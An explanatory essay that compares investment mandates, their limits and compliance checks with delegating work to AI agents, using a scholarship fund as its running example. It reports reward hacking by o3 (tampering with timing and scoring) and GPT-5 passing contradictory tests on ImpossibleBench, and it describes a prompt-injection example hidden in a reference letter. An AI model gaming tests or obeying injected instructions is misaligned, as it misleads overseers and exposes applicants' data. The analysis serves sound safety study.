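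The parties settled in December 2001, during the trial. Merrill Lynch admitted no liability and paid an undisclosed sum, which PLANSPONSOR's *In Depth* (2001) put at around £70 million. The court therefore never decided what the 3% meant, whether missing it was a breach of contract or only evidence of poor supervision, or how much of the loss was bad luck. Many lawyers and journalists had expected a large number of similar claims. According to CMS, the only other claim reported to have recovered any money was by the Sainsbury's pension fund, which also settled.

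### How managers respond to the measure

A manager who knows how the client will measure the results can improve the measurement without improving the portfolio. Roll (1992), in *A Mean/Variance Analysis of Tracking Error*, showed that this can happen even when the manager follows the mandate faithfully. He considered a manager who aims to beat the benchmark by a chosen amount, G, with as little tracking error as possible. Let m_B be the benchmark's expected return and m_0 that of the least risky portfolio available. The variance of the manager's portfolio is then

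V_P = V_B + [G² + 2G(m_B − m_0)] / d

where V_B is the benchmark's variance and d is a constant that depends on the available assets. The benchmark normally has a higher expected return than the least risky portfolio, so everything added to V_B is positive and the client ends up with more total risk than the benchmark.

Suppose the benchmark has an expected return of 6% and a volatility of 12%, the least risky portfolio has an expected return of 3% and a volatility of 6.3%, and d is 0.15. A manager who aims to beat the benchmark by one percentage point with the least possible tracking error ends up with a portfolio that has an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 13.8%. Another portfolio has the same expected return and a volatility of only 12.1%, but the manager avoids it because its tracking error is higher. In Roll's model the manager makes the same bets whatever the benchmark is,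 so the client's portfolio inherits any inefficiency in the benchmark.

Roll assumed that the manager knows the true expected returns and risks. Real managers have to estimate them, and a portfolio that looks more efficient on paper may only reflect larger estimation errors. This is a decent reason to keep managers close to an index. The problem Roll identified can also be partly fixed. Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, found that requiring the portfolio's total volatility to match the benchmark's could improve its performance considerably.

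A manager who has fallen behind the benchmark may also be tempted to gamble. Suppose a manager is 4 points behind at the end of June. With an annual tracking error of 3 points and no particular skill, the chance of catching up by the end of December is about 3%. With a tracking error of 9 points, it rises to about 26%, but so does the chance of falling another 4 points behind. The manager may find this attractive if finishing 8 points behind is hardly worse for their career than finishing 4 points behind, but the client bears the loss and has no reason to want the extra risk.

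Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether managers who are behind take more risk, using 334 growth-oriented American mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. They sorted funds by their returns in the first part of each year and compared each fund's volatility before and after that point. Funds that were behind tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead. Busse (2001) repeated the analysis with daily returns instead of monthly ones, and the effect disappeared. He traced the earlier result to a bias in volatility estimates based on monthly data. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that managers who were behind took less risk when they were in danger of losing their jobs and more when they were not. The evidence that lagging managers always take more risk is therefore weak, but there is fairly good evidence that the consequences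 of losing affect how much risk they take.

Managers can also choose an easier benchmark. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance Evaluation and Self-Designated Benchmark Indexes in the Mutual Fund Industry*, compared the benchmarks in American share funds' prospectuses with the funds' holdings between 1994 and 2004. Almost a third named an index that didn't match their style, such as an index of large companies when the fund mostly held small ones. Investors put more money into funds that beat these mismatched indices, even after he controlled for better measures of performance. Some funds may have chosen a famous index only because customers recognised it. That explanation fits less well with later research by Mullally and Rossi, who found that funds changing their benchmarks tended to add indices with low past returns and drop ones with high past returns, which made the funds' records look better.

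These funds chose their own benchmarks. Under a mandate, the client can keep that decision, and in the CFA Institute's sample wording only the investment committee may change a benchmark. Norway's ministry also sets the benchmark, but it takes advice from Norges Bank, which has the most expertise and an obvious interest in which one is chosen. The ministry therefore requires the staff who prepare this advice to be independent of anyone whose results the advice could affect.

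### Objectives that leave something out

Managers know a lot about what clients want beyond the benchmark, and have legal and professional reasons to care about it. An AI agent may have only the objective it was given. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies mathematically what happens when that objective is incomplete.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes eventually compete. The person gives an AI system an objective that covers only some of them, and the system keeps improving that objective indefinitely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the system can always improve its objective by shifting resources from an omitted attribute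 to one the objective covers.

This might be tolerable if the lowest value isn't too bad. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person's wellbeing then eventually falls below any given level, however carefully they chose the J attributes. The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

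In their example, a company that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of its community. It can measure the first two most easily, so it optimises those. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same could happen with an AI agent answering the scholarship fund's letters if the trustees judged it by how quickly it closed enquiries. At first it would clear a backlog, which everyone would welcome. After that, it could close enquiries faster by giving curt answers or telling people with complicated problems that they weren't eligible.

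The theorem depends on the system optimising a fixed objective indefinitely. A real agent with modest powers and a few weeks of work might stop while value was still rising. The model doesn't predict how soon value starts to decline, so it gives more reason to worry about leaving an agent unattended for a long time than about giving it a single task.

However, AI agents have also pursued the measure at the expense of its purpose in short tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring system in about 30% of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks. One task required a fast program. o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and tampered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether the user intended such behaviour, and it said no each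 time. On a broader set of tasks the rate was below 1%, possibly because o3 could not see how METR would score them.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built a cleaner benchmark, *ImpossibleBench*, from programming tasks in which the written instructions contradict the automated tests. An agent can pass these tests only by violating the instructions, so every pass means it put the measure first. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. The tasks are artificial, and an agent might reasonably wonder which demand to obey. But the instructions told it to follow the specification and report any conflict, as a conscientious employee probably would have done.

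Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to have the system hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. If it can, and the objective values the listed attributes correctly, each improvement in the objective is a real one. A tracking-error limit works a little like this by keeping a portfolio near an index whose liquidity and diversification the client has accepted without having to describe them. The protection is imperfect, which is why Norway sets additional limits. Holding omitted attributes fixed is harder for an AI agent, because somebody must prevent the agent from affecting many things that nobody has listed.

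The other remedy is for a person to regularly revise the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees an improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources, doesn't obstruct the revisions, and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. Quarterly reviews may be frequent enough for a bond portfolio, but an AI agent could send 1,000 bad letters in one night.

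### When no passive alternative exists

Both the tracking-error limit and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy compare the agent's work with a baseline. For a share portfolio, the obvious baseline is the index, because the client could have bought that instead. There is no equivalent baseline for an agent that answers letters. Investment clients have a milder version of this problem with assets that don't trade on an exchange.

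One solution is to compare an investment with what the client gave up to make it. In the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Forslag til endringer i mandatet for forvaltningen av Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2016), a letter to Norges Bank, the ministry set out its plan to take property out of the fund's benchmark and count property investments towards the tracking-error limit instead. The fund now compares its property with the shares and bonds it sold to buy that property. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report* states that property did worse than those shares and bonds and reduced the fund's return relative to its benchmark. The comparison shows whether owning property paid off for Norway, but it is less useful for judging whether the managers chose good buildings, because even excellent ones would have lagged if shares had risen sharply.

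Another solution is to compare managers with their peers. The CFA Institute's sample policy does this for private equity, but notes that peer groups violate several of its own requirements for a benchmark. A client can't invest in the average of other people's private equity funds, and can't know in advance which funds that average will include. Norges Bank manages its petroleum buffer portfolio without a benchmark index. The portfolio holds foreign currency for transfers and exchange transactions on the government's behalf. Having no benchmark seems reasonable here, since the money's main purpose is to be available when the government needs it, and the bank can check fairly easily whether it was.

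For an AI agent, the baseline could be what would have happened without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) to penalise an AI system according to how far the world departs from how it would have been had the system never existed. This baseline resembles a passive benchmark, but somebody has to estimate it, whereas an index provider publishes its figures every day.

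The scholarship fund's secretary could run a smaller version of that comparison as an experiment. The secretary could personally answer 50 of the summer's 500 enquiries, chosen at random, and the trustees could then compare both sets of replies without knowing who wrote them. This meets the CFA Institute's tests reasonably well, because the trustees could have had the secretary answer everything, they can define the comparison in advance, and the random choice makes the sample representative. It would probably catch an agent that was habitually curt or careless. But if only one of the 500 applicants had missed the deadline because of a bereavement, the sample would have a 90% chance of leaving that person out, and the trustees would then have nothing to compare the agent's decision with.

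## Limits on what the manager may buy and do

A manager can pursue an agreed objective in ways the client would never accept, such as borrowing heavily or putting half the fund into one company. Investment guidelines therefore also limit what the manager may hold and do. Together these limits define the permitted set, which contains every portfolio the manager can choose without breaching the mandate.

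### Common limits and how they combine

The table gives a sample clause for each common type of limit. Most paraphrase the CFA Institute's fictitious samples or Partners Capital's *How to Write an Investment Policy Statement* (2022), a promotional guide from an investment firm. The clause on credit quality is one the scholarship trustees might write for their bond manager. BBB− is the lowest investment grade on Standard & Poor's scale, which ranks bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay.

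| Limit | Sample clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible instruments | No land or buildings abroad, and foreign securities only from countries that protect shareholders well enough | CFA Institute |
| Asset-class bands | Global shares between 40% and 56% of the fund, with a target of 49% | Partners Capital |
| Concentration | No more than 5% in any one asset or 10% in any one outside fund | Partners Capital |
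| Credit quality | No bond rated below BBB− | Scholarship fund |
| Liquidity | At least 10% in assets that the manager can sell quickly without lowering their price much | CFA Institute |
| Borrowing | Debt of no more than 20% of the fund's value | Partners Capital |
| Derivatives | No derivatives that have the same effect as borrowing | CFA Institute |
| Exclusions | No business with any revenue from nuclear power or armaments | CFA Institute |

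Limits that look tight individually can be loose in combination. Partners Capital's example sets a minimum, a target and a maximum for ten types of asset. The minimums add up to only 55% of the fund, so the manager decides where the other 45% goes. Listed shares and private equity together could make up anything from 48% to 78%. If both fell by a third and nothing else moved, the fund would lose 16% of its value at the lowest permitted allocation and 26% at the highest.

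The derivatives clause stops the manager from getting round the limit on borrowing. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on some other asset. Suppose the scholarship fund owned £3 million of shares and its manager signed futures contracts committing it to buy another £1.5 million of shares later at a price fixed now. The fund would put up only a small deposit and borrow nothing. But if shares fell by 10%, it would lose £450,000 instead of £300,000. The CFA Institute's sample therefore defines leverage by the fund's exposure to an asset, whether that exposure comes from a loan or a contract.

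Liquidity limits need similar care. The sample in the table belongs to a college endowment that expects to pay out up to 7% of its value each year, so 10% leaves some margin. Partners Capital's example caps hard-to-sell assets at 40%, or at 50% when counting money the fund has promised to such investments but not yet paid. Suppose the scholarship fund had £1.05 million in private funds and had promised them another £450,000, which would satisfy both caps. If its other assets then fell by a third and the private funds called in the promised money, hard-to-sell assets would make up about 64% of what was left. The trustees might have to sell shares at a bad time to pay the September grants.

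Some limits make sense only given facts outside the account. Partners Capital explains that clients usually exclude a whole class of assets because they already own plenty of it elsewhere. Its example is a client who works in private equity and doesn't want more of it. A manager who saw only the account might think this exclusion was a mistake.

### Powers the manager never receives

All the limits above are promises by the manager. If the manager puts 8% of the fund into one company despite a 5% limit, the trustees have good grounds to complain, but the fund still owns the shares.

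A client can protect itself more directly by withholding a power. The manager can usually tell the custodian to buy and sell, but cannot take money out. If the manager asked the custodian to send £200,000 to the manager's own bank account, the custodian should refuse. This makes theft much harder, because an ordinary purchase only swaps the client's cash for an asset that the custodian holds for the client. Bernard Madoff's firm, which collapsed in December 2008, showed the danger of combining the two roles. It held its clients' assets itself and sent them statements of trades that had never taken place.

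Clients can withhold other powers too. Under Partners Capital's division of responsibilities, a discretionary manager may buy and sell investment funds, but the client's signatories authorise cash withdrawals. The signatories also sign every commitment to a private market fund, so that the client fully understands how long the commitment will last. In one of the CFA Institute's samples, a foundation's chief financial officer can take advice on how to vote the foundation's shares but cannot delegate the vote.

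Separate custody does little to prevent bad trades. The custodian checks that the instruction comes from an authorised manager and that the asset arrives in exchange for the money, but it doesn't normally judge whether the price was sensible. A manager can therefore move money out of the fund by buying an overpriced bond from a friend's company, and the trade can look routine. The client needs to withhold the powers the manager doesn't need and set written limits on those it grants.

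### How large the permitted set should be

Economists have a theory of how much freedom to give an agent who knows more than the principal but wants something slightly different. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace it to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. In this theory, the principal can't use pay to correct the agent's preferences. In the version that Alonso and Matouschek (2008) analysed in *Optimal delegation*, the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks its favourite.

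*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out Holmström's standard case before changing one of its assumptions. That case fits the scholarship fund fairly well. Let θ be the best fraction of the fund to hold in shares this year. The manager knows θ, while the trustees know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager would like to hold a larger fraction, θ + b, perhaps because shares bring in higher fees. If the manager holds y, the trustees' loss is (y − θ)², so an error of 20 percentage points is four times as bad as an error of 10.

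With full discretion, the manager always holds b too much, so the loss is b². If the trustees instead fix the fraction, their best choice is one half, and their expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

They could also set a cap, c. The manager then holds θ + b whenever that is below c, and holds c otherwise. The cap therefore binds whenever θ is greater than c − b. Over those cases θ averages (c − b + 1)/2, and the trustees do best if the cap equals that average. Solving for c gives

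c = 1 − b

With this cap, the manager holds b too much whenever θ is below 1 − 2b. Above that point the error ranges from b too much to b too little. The expected loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

Suppose b is 0.25, so the manager always wants 25 points more in shares than is best for the fund. The trustees should set the cap at 75%. If the best figure is 30%, the manager holds 55%, and the cap has no effect. If the best figure is above 50%, the manager holds 75%, the average of the best figures in that range. The expected loss is 0.042, compared with 0.063 under full discretion and 0.083 with no discretion. The typical errors, which are the square roots of these losses, are about 20, 25 and 29 points, so the cap helps, but the manager's bias still causes a large error.

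At b = 0.5 the cap falls to 50%. Since this manager never wants less than 50%, the fund always holds exactly 50%. The expected loss is again 0.083, so the trustees would do just as well without the manager's knowledge. For any larger bias they should make the decision themselves.

The trustees would do worse on average if they also banned some decisions in the middle. Suppose they prohibited everything between 40% and 60%. A manager who wanted 47% would go down to 40%, which helps the trustees, but one who wanted 53% would go up to 60%. These jumps cancel out on average but make the errors more variable, so a gap of width w adds w²/12 to the expected loss in the cases it affects. According to Anesi and Seidmann, Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991 that a simple cap is optimal in the standard case. Alonso and Matouschek found that an unbroken range of decisions is also optimal more generally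 if the two parties' preferences are close enough.

Anesi and Seidmann showed that gaps can be very useful if only a few situations are possible. Suppose the best figure for shares is always 0%, 50% or 100%, and the manager always wants 20 points more than that. The trustees could permit only those three figures. When 0% is best, the manager would like 20%, which is closer to 0% than to 50%, so the manager chooses 0%, as the trustees want. The same happens in the other two situations. This works because the figures are far enough apart that the next one up is further from what the manager wants.

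Managers also have to do research before they know more than the client. Ball and Gao studied an agent who must make an effort to learn the best decision. A tight mandate gives such an agent little reason to try, since it could hardly use what it learned. If the agent's bias is small, the principal should set a higher cap than usual and ban the decisions around the agent's default, which is the one it would make without doing any research. This does more harm when the agent is unbiased, because the principal has the same default and loses it too. If the agent is slightly biased, the principal can ban the agent's default and keep its own. A principal can therefore be better off with some bias, although the ideal amount was never more than about 0.045 in their main example. Trustees probably won't look for a slightly biased manager, but they should probably expect less research from one they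 restrict tightly.

### What the trustees would have to know

To set the cap at 1 − b, the trustees must know b and how likely each value of θ is, and be sure that the manager will obey the cap. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, notes that this literature has focused mainly on a single decision along one dimension, such as the fraction held in shares. A real mandate covers hundreds of holdings.

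Trustees who underestimate the manager's bias may set the cap too high. A cap of 90% suits a manager with a bias of 10 points, but if the bias is really 40 points, the expected loss with that cap is about 0.102, which is worse than giving the manager no discretion. A cap is also useless if the bias runs the other way. A manager who is afraid of losing the client might hold too few shares, and the trustees would then need a minimum instead. This may be one reason why asset-class bands usually have both a minimum and a maximum.

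*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* studies a principal who is uncertain about the agent's preferences. If the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that the principal strongly dislikes bad outcomes, it does best to set a single cap for all agents rather than offer several sets of terms and let agents reveal their preferences by what they choose. This is reassuring for clients who use standard limits, but they still have to choose the level.

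The problem is worse for AI agents, because a client has at least some idea of how managers earn their fees and what tempts them. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider it unrealistic to assume that a person knows an AI system's bias.

### What limits cost in practice

*Why Constrain Your Mutual Fund Manager?* (Almazan, Brown and colleagues, 2004) examines restrictions on American share funds between 1994 and 2000, such as bans on borrowing, short selling and derivatives. These restrictions were more common at funds whose boards had more insiders, which suggests that funds use them partly as a substitute for supervision. Risk-adjusted returns were similar for funds with many restrictions and funds with few.

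This finding is evidence against the view that restrictions usually do serious damage to returns, but it doesn't prove that they do no damage. The funds weren't assigned their restrictions at random, and a fund that would have suffered from a ban on derivatives probably didn't adopt one. Some managers may also not have wanted to do what their funds prohibited.

Jorion's work on tracking error can be used to calculate how much expected return a client gives up by capping a portfolio's total volatility. The manager in the earlier example aimed to beat a benchmark by one point, with a tracking error of about 2.6 points, and ended up with a volatility of 13.8% instead of the benchmark's 12%. If the client keeps the tracking error the same but also caps volatility at 12%, Jorion's formula gives a maximum expected lead over the benchmark of about 0.55 points. The client gives up 0.45 points of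 expected return and avoids 1.8 points of volatility. That seems a reasonable trade for a client who worries about total losses, though it depends on estimates of return and risk that could easily be wrong.

He and Xiong (2013) argue in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* that narrow mandates help clients motivate managers, a reason largely separate from how dangerous the assets are. If a client hires someone to study Japanese shares but also lets them buy anything else, a good result is weaker evidence of how hard they worked on Japanese shares, so rewarding good results does less to encourage that work. Freedom is especially risky when the manager can buy assets that usually earn a little and occasionally lose a lot, because the gains look like skill until the loss arrives. In their model, most managers should therefore have narrow mandates, with exceptions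 for the extremely talented.

The cost of narrow mandates appears when prices in one market collapse. Managers elsewhere may see bargains there, but their mandates don't let them buy. Money then doesn't move to where it would earn the most, even though each client may have chosen sensibly. This is a theoretical result, so it doesn't show how much return a narrow mandate is likely to cost a client.

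### Closed lists and open action spaces

A list of eligible securities forbids anything not on it, so it protects the client from new types of bond the client has never heard of. The custodian's record also shows every holding, and most of the harm a bad trade does to the client appears in the value of the account.

An AI agent's actions are much harder to list. The scholarship fund's secretary could give an agent only one tool, for emailing applicants, and the list of tools would be as closed as any list of bonds. But the agent could still use an email to promise a grant, reveal another applicant's address or give a family bad legal advice. The secretary could prohibit all three and still overlook other harmful uses, which the agent would then be permitted to make of the tool.

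Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, consider it infeasible to list every operation an AI agent may perform, so they propose limiting the resources it can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. This works well for files and databases, because an agent cannot leak applicants' medical records if it cannot open them. However, the secretary has to let the agent see some information so it can answer enquiries, and restricting access doesn't determine what the agent does with that information.

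Another difference is that the agent's mistakes may do harm that never appears in the fund's accounts. If the agent wrongly tells a student that she isn't eligible, she loses a chance of £2,000 but the fund loses no money. If it emails a school 40 times about one reference, the school's staff have to deal with the emails. Investments also have side effects, which is why some clients exclude arms makers, but those clients already know which effects bother them. The secretary may learn about the 40 emails only if the school complains.

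The secretary can limit the agent to a smaller set of actions, though this makes it somewhat less useful. For late applications, the agent might have only three options: grant two extra days, send a standard refusal or pass the case to the secretary. This resembles the short menu of decisions that Anesi and Seidmann found useful when few situations are possible. The last option matters most because it gives the agent a safe way to handle a case nobody anticipated, such as the applicant with a bereavement. However, this option only helps if the agent recognises that the case is unusual.

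### Payment mandates for AI agents

Purchases are among the easier activities to limit, because each has a seller and a price. Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by AI agents. In this protocol, a mandate is a cryptographically signed digital document, so others can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since.

The first version has three kinds of mandate. If the user is present, the agent fills a basket and the user signs a Cart Mandate for those exact items and that price. If the user will be away, the user signs an Intent Mandate in advance, which describes the purchase in ordinary language and can restrict the agent to particular sellers or products and set a time when the authority expires. A Payment Mandate shows the bank and the card network that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

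A Cart Mandate works like an advisory service, because the user approves each purchase. An Intent Mandate is closer to a very narrow discretionary mandate. The secretary might use one to have an agent buy six train tickets for interview candidates from one rail company, for up to £60 each, by Friday. The agent could choose the trains without asking. If it bought a television instead, the signed document would show that it had no authority to.

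But the agent could comply with every checkable limit and still buy a £58 ticket for a train that arrives an hour after the interview. The plain-language description might rule this out, but somebody has to interpret it, and a payment network isn't well placed to do that. The protocol also has nothing to check when an agent does something that involves no immediate payment, such as promising an applicant a grant.

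### Authority that narrows as agents pass it on

AI agents often hand parts of their work to other agents. The secretary's agent might ask a translation agent to translate a reference letter from Polish, and the translation agent might use a third agent to read the handwriting. Each of them needs some authority, and the secretary may not know that the second and third exist.

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, require authority to narrow at every step, a property that security researchers call attenuation. Let P₀ be everything the secretary may do, and let Rₙ be the restrictions that apply at the nth step. The nth agent's permissions are then

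Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ ∩ Rₙ

so no agent can ever do something that the one before it could not. The secretary's agent might have access to all the applicants' letters until the end of August, and give the translation agent access to one letter for ten minutes.

Many websites and apps use a standard called OAuth, which lets someone give an app limited access to an account without revealing the password. The app receives a token that specifies what it may do. Ibrahim and Li say this suits apps with predictable behaviour, but a token's contents are fixed once the user approves it, and a chain of agents would need several tokens nested inside one another. They would rather have the system check each action when the agent attempts it, including who the agent is, whose authority it is using, and whether conditions on things like time or network still hold. They designed these checks to add to an organisation's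 existing access rules, so the organisation wouldn't have to rewrite those rules for a new AI agent.

The main benefit is that the limit doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document the agent reads. A reference letter could contain a hidden line telling the translation agent to forward every applicant's file to a stranger. An agent with access to only one letter couldn't obey, even if the line fooled it. A custodian provides the same kind of protection. Ibrahim and Li give formal proofs for their framework and measure how much it slows a system down, but their measurements used synthetic data, and real organisations have messier rules.

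Narrowing each agent's authority doesn't limit what all of them can do together. Suppose the secretary's agent may spend £100 on any one purchase and gives ten other agents the same limit. None of them has more authority than the first agent, but together they could spend £1,000 at once. Investment clients who employ several managers have the same problem. The CFA Institute advises a client whose managers have different borrowing limits to make someone responsible for monitoring the total. For AI agents, the simplest solution is probably to have them all draw on one account with its own cap.

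### Delegating to a system with different aims

The theory of optimal delegation deals with how much freedom a principal should give an agent it has already found. Herrmann and colleagues ask whether a principal should delegate to an AI system at all when the system's values differ from its own. They consider how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it.

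Their main result is that a person would be willing to delegate every kind of decision to a system only if, after learning its beliefs and values, the person would rank the possible actions as the system does. That amounts to nearly perfect alignment. For a limited range of problems, a person can accept a system with somewhat different values if its knowledge makes up for the difference. They point out that people do this when they pay a financial adviser fees they would rather avoid.

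In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains one of four equally likely amounts, a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it closed. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before deciding, but he values money differently from Alice and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should let Bob decide. I don't think their figures support this. They use a score that counts avoided losses as gains, and Bob's fee makes the avoided loss look larger. In dollars, Bob's decisions earn Alice about $23 on average before the fee, so hiring him leaves her about $27 worse off than leaving the box closed. With a fee of $10, she would be better off hiring him, so their general point still holds.

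An agent's reach, meaning the options open to it, can matter as much as its values. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can choose from three boxes and Bob from five, and his extra two never lose money. If each available box is equally likely to come up, an average box is worth about 0.67 to Alice and 1.90 to Bob. She would gain by paying him anything less than 1.23, the difference, to act for her. But extra reach could equally expose her to worse boxes. For the scholarship fund, an agent that can use the web might find a cheaper venue for interviews, but it might also sign the fund up to a contract that the secretary could never have made by email. Limiting an agent's tools and permissions limits its reach, so it can turn a bad delegation into a good one without changing the agent's values.

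To use this approach, the secretary would need a reasonable idea of which problems the agent will meet and how often, which is realistic for train tickets but much less so for a summer of correspondence. The framework also treats people and AI systems as perfectly rational, and its scoring method covers only decisions to accept or reject a gamble. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn from experience when to delegate, but add that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The secretary could find out without much risk whether an agent is good at sending appointment reminders, but learning the same way whether to give it access to the fund's bank account could cost £3 million.

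## Checking for breaches and correcting them

A limit protects a client only if somebody notices when the manager exceeds it. At investment firms, compliance staff who work separately from the traders usually check orders before a trade and holdings afterwards. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) points out that good results don't excuse a breach. A manager who puts 15% of a fund into one company against a 10% limit has broken the mandate even if the shares double.

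### From a written clause to a blocked order

Suppose one manager runs the scholarship fund's entire £3 million, and the guidelines allow no more than 10% of it in any one company. Before trading starts, the compliance staff turn that limit into a rule that software can apply, which means settling questions the trustees probably never discussed. If the fund owns £200,000 of a water company's shares (6.7% of the fund) and £150,000 of its bonds (5%), it breaches the limit only if the rule adds the two together. The staff must also decide whether a subsidiary counts as the same company as its parent.

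The software also needs a description of every security, including its issuer, type and credit rating. Firms get much of this from outside data providers. The software can apply a rule against corporate bonds only to bonds that have been labelled as corporate. Some clauses are hard to code. For example, no formula reliably identifies companies in financial difficulty, so staff would have to use a rough substitute, such as a credit rating, or review the holdings themselves.

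Now suppose a retailer's shares make up £285,000 of the fund, or 9.5%, and the manager wants to spend another £30,000 of the fund's cash on them. The software calculates that the retailer would make up 10.5% of the fund after the purchase, so it blocks the order. The manager can cut the order to £15,000 or ask the trustees to waive the limit. Mistakes are cheapest to catch at this pre-trade check, because the fund hasn't yet bought anything it would have to sell.

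Pre-trade checks can still miss a breach. Two traders might each order £10,000 of the retailer's shares at the same moment. Either order alone would take the holding to 9.8%, but together they would take it to 10.2%, and software that doesn't count unfinished orders would let both through. So the staff also run a post-trade check of the fund's actual holdings, often overnight.

### Active and passive breaches

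A post-trade check can find a breach on a day when the manager didn't trade. Suppose the manager never bought the extra shares, but the retailer's share price rose by 10% while the rest of the fund stayed flat. The holding would then be worth £313,500 in a fund of £3,028,500, or about 10.4%. This is a passive breach, because the market caused it. The £30,000 purchase would have been an active breach, although it would have left the fund with almost the same percentage in the retailer. Staff can't tell the two cases apart from the holdings alone, so they also need the record of trades.

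If a holding makes up a fraction w of the fund, and its value grows by a factor g relative to everything else, its new fraction is

w′ = wg / (wg + 1 − w)

If the retailer's shares make up 9.5% of the fund, a rise of about 6% relative to the rest of the fund would take them over the 10% limit. At 8%, the rise would have to be about 28%. A manager who wants to avoid passive breaches should therefore stop buying well below the limit. Withdrawals can also cause passive breaches. A £294,000 holding is 9.8% of the fund in August, but 10.1% after the trustees withdraw £100,000 for the September grants.

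Mandates often treat passive breaches more leniently, barring the manager from buying more but allowing some time to reduce the holding. In the retailer's case, selling £10,650 of shares would be enough and cost very little. But if the holding were a rarely traded bond, a rushed sale might cost the fund more than the small excess was putting at risk.

### Curing a breach and paying for it

Once the staff have classed a breach, they report it to the client and the manager corrects it, usually by selling the excess. If the manager was at fault, the firm normally also pays for any loss. Suppose the £30,000 order had gone through and the retailer's shares had fallen by 20% before anyone noticed the breach. The fund would have held £15,000 more than the mandate allowed, so the breach would have cost it £3,000. The trustees would bear the £60,000 loss on the permitted £300,000, since the manager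 had the authority to take that risk.

Even the £3,000 is open to argument. If the manager would otherwise have put the £15,000 into other shares that fell by 5%, the breach made the fund only £2,250 worse off. The agreement should specify which comparison to use, because the two sides will prefer different ones after a loss.

If the shares had risen instead, the fund would typically keep the gain. The firm pays for the losses from a breach and gets none of the profits, so it has no reason to gamble on one. But it does have a financial reason to decide that something was not a breach.

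### A miscoded security at Western Asset

Western Asset Management, a Californian firm that invested mainly for institutions, had a published policy of this kind. In January 2007 it began buying certificates from a private offering whose documents barred pension plans covered by ERISA. Western Asset eventually bought $204 million of them for 233 accounts, according to *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin on JD Supra. More than $90 million went to 99 ERISA clients.

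The firm's compliance system should have prevented this, because it rejected any trade that conflicted with a client's coded limits before the firm could allocate it to that client. The staff had originally coded the certificates as an asset-backed security, which ERISA clients could not hold. The day after the first purchase, a compliance officer followed up an exception from the overnight check and had the type changed to corporate debt. Market data providers also described the certificates as a corporate security, so this may have looked like a routine correction. But the change automatically made the certificates permissible for ERISA clients in the system. The compliance staff relied on data providers and the trading desk to describe new securities, and did not independently review the offering documents.

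After that, the software could apply the ERISA rule correctly to every trade and find nothing wrong. Running the same rule again overnight would not have helped, because it would have used the same label. The custodian's record wouldn't have revealed the error either, since the accounts did hold the certificates.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2014), called the mistake a coding error, while the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Department and Securities and Exchange Commission reach combined $21M* states that the firm "overrode the system". Both descriptions fit, because the officer changed the label deliberately but may not have realised that this removed a legal restriction. A firm would be wise to have a second person approve any label change that lets clients hold something they previously couldn't.

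In October 2008 a former client told the firm that the certificates were unsuitable for ERISA clients. The firm restored the block and investigated. In December its compliance committee concluded, based on the investigation and advice from in-house and outside lawyers, that the firm had not breached any client's guidelines or made a transaction that ERISA prohibited. But the staff had searched the guidelines for keywords and missed relevant clauses for two of one client's accounts. The committee never discussed whether the firm's error policy required it to tell the clients, as JD Supra's summary also records.

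The firm considered selling in early 2009 but held on because the price had fallen. It finally sold in May and June, for much less than it had paid. Most of the affected clients heard nothing until August 2010, and by then, according to the National Law Review, the firm knew that the SEC was investigating.

The concealment made the case much worse. If the firm had followed its policy in October 2008, it would have told the clients, sold the certificates and covered the losses. Instead, the clients didn't know about the error, so they could not claim compensation or decide whether to hold or sell during the eight months before the firm sold. The SEC charged the firm under a fraud provision that also covers negligence. It also criticised the firm's narrow definition of an "error", because the firm had asked whether it had broken its clients' guidelines when it had plainly given them a security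 they were not allowed to buy.

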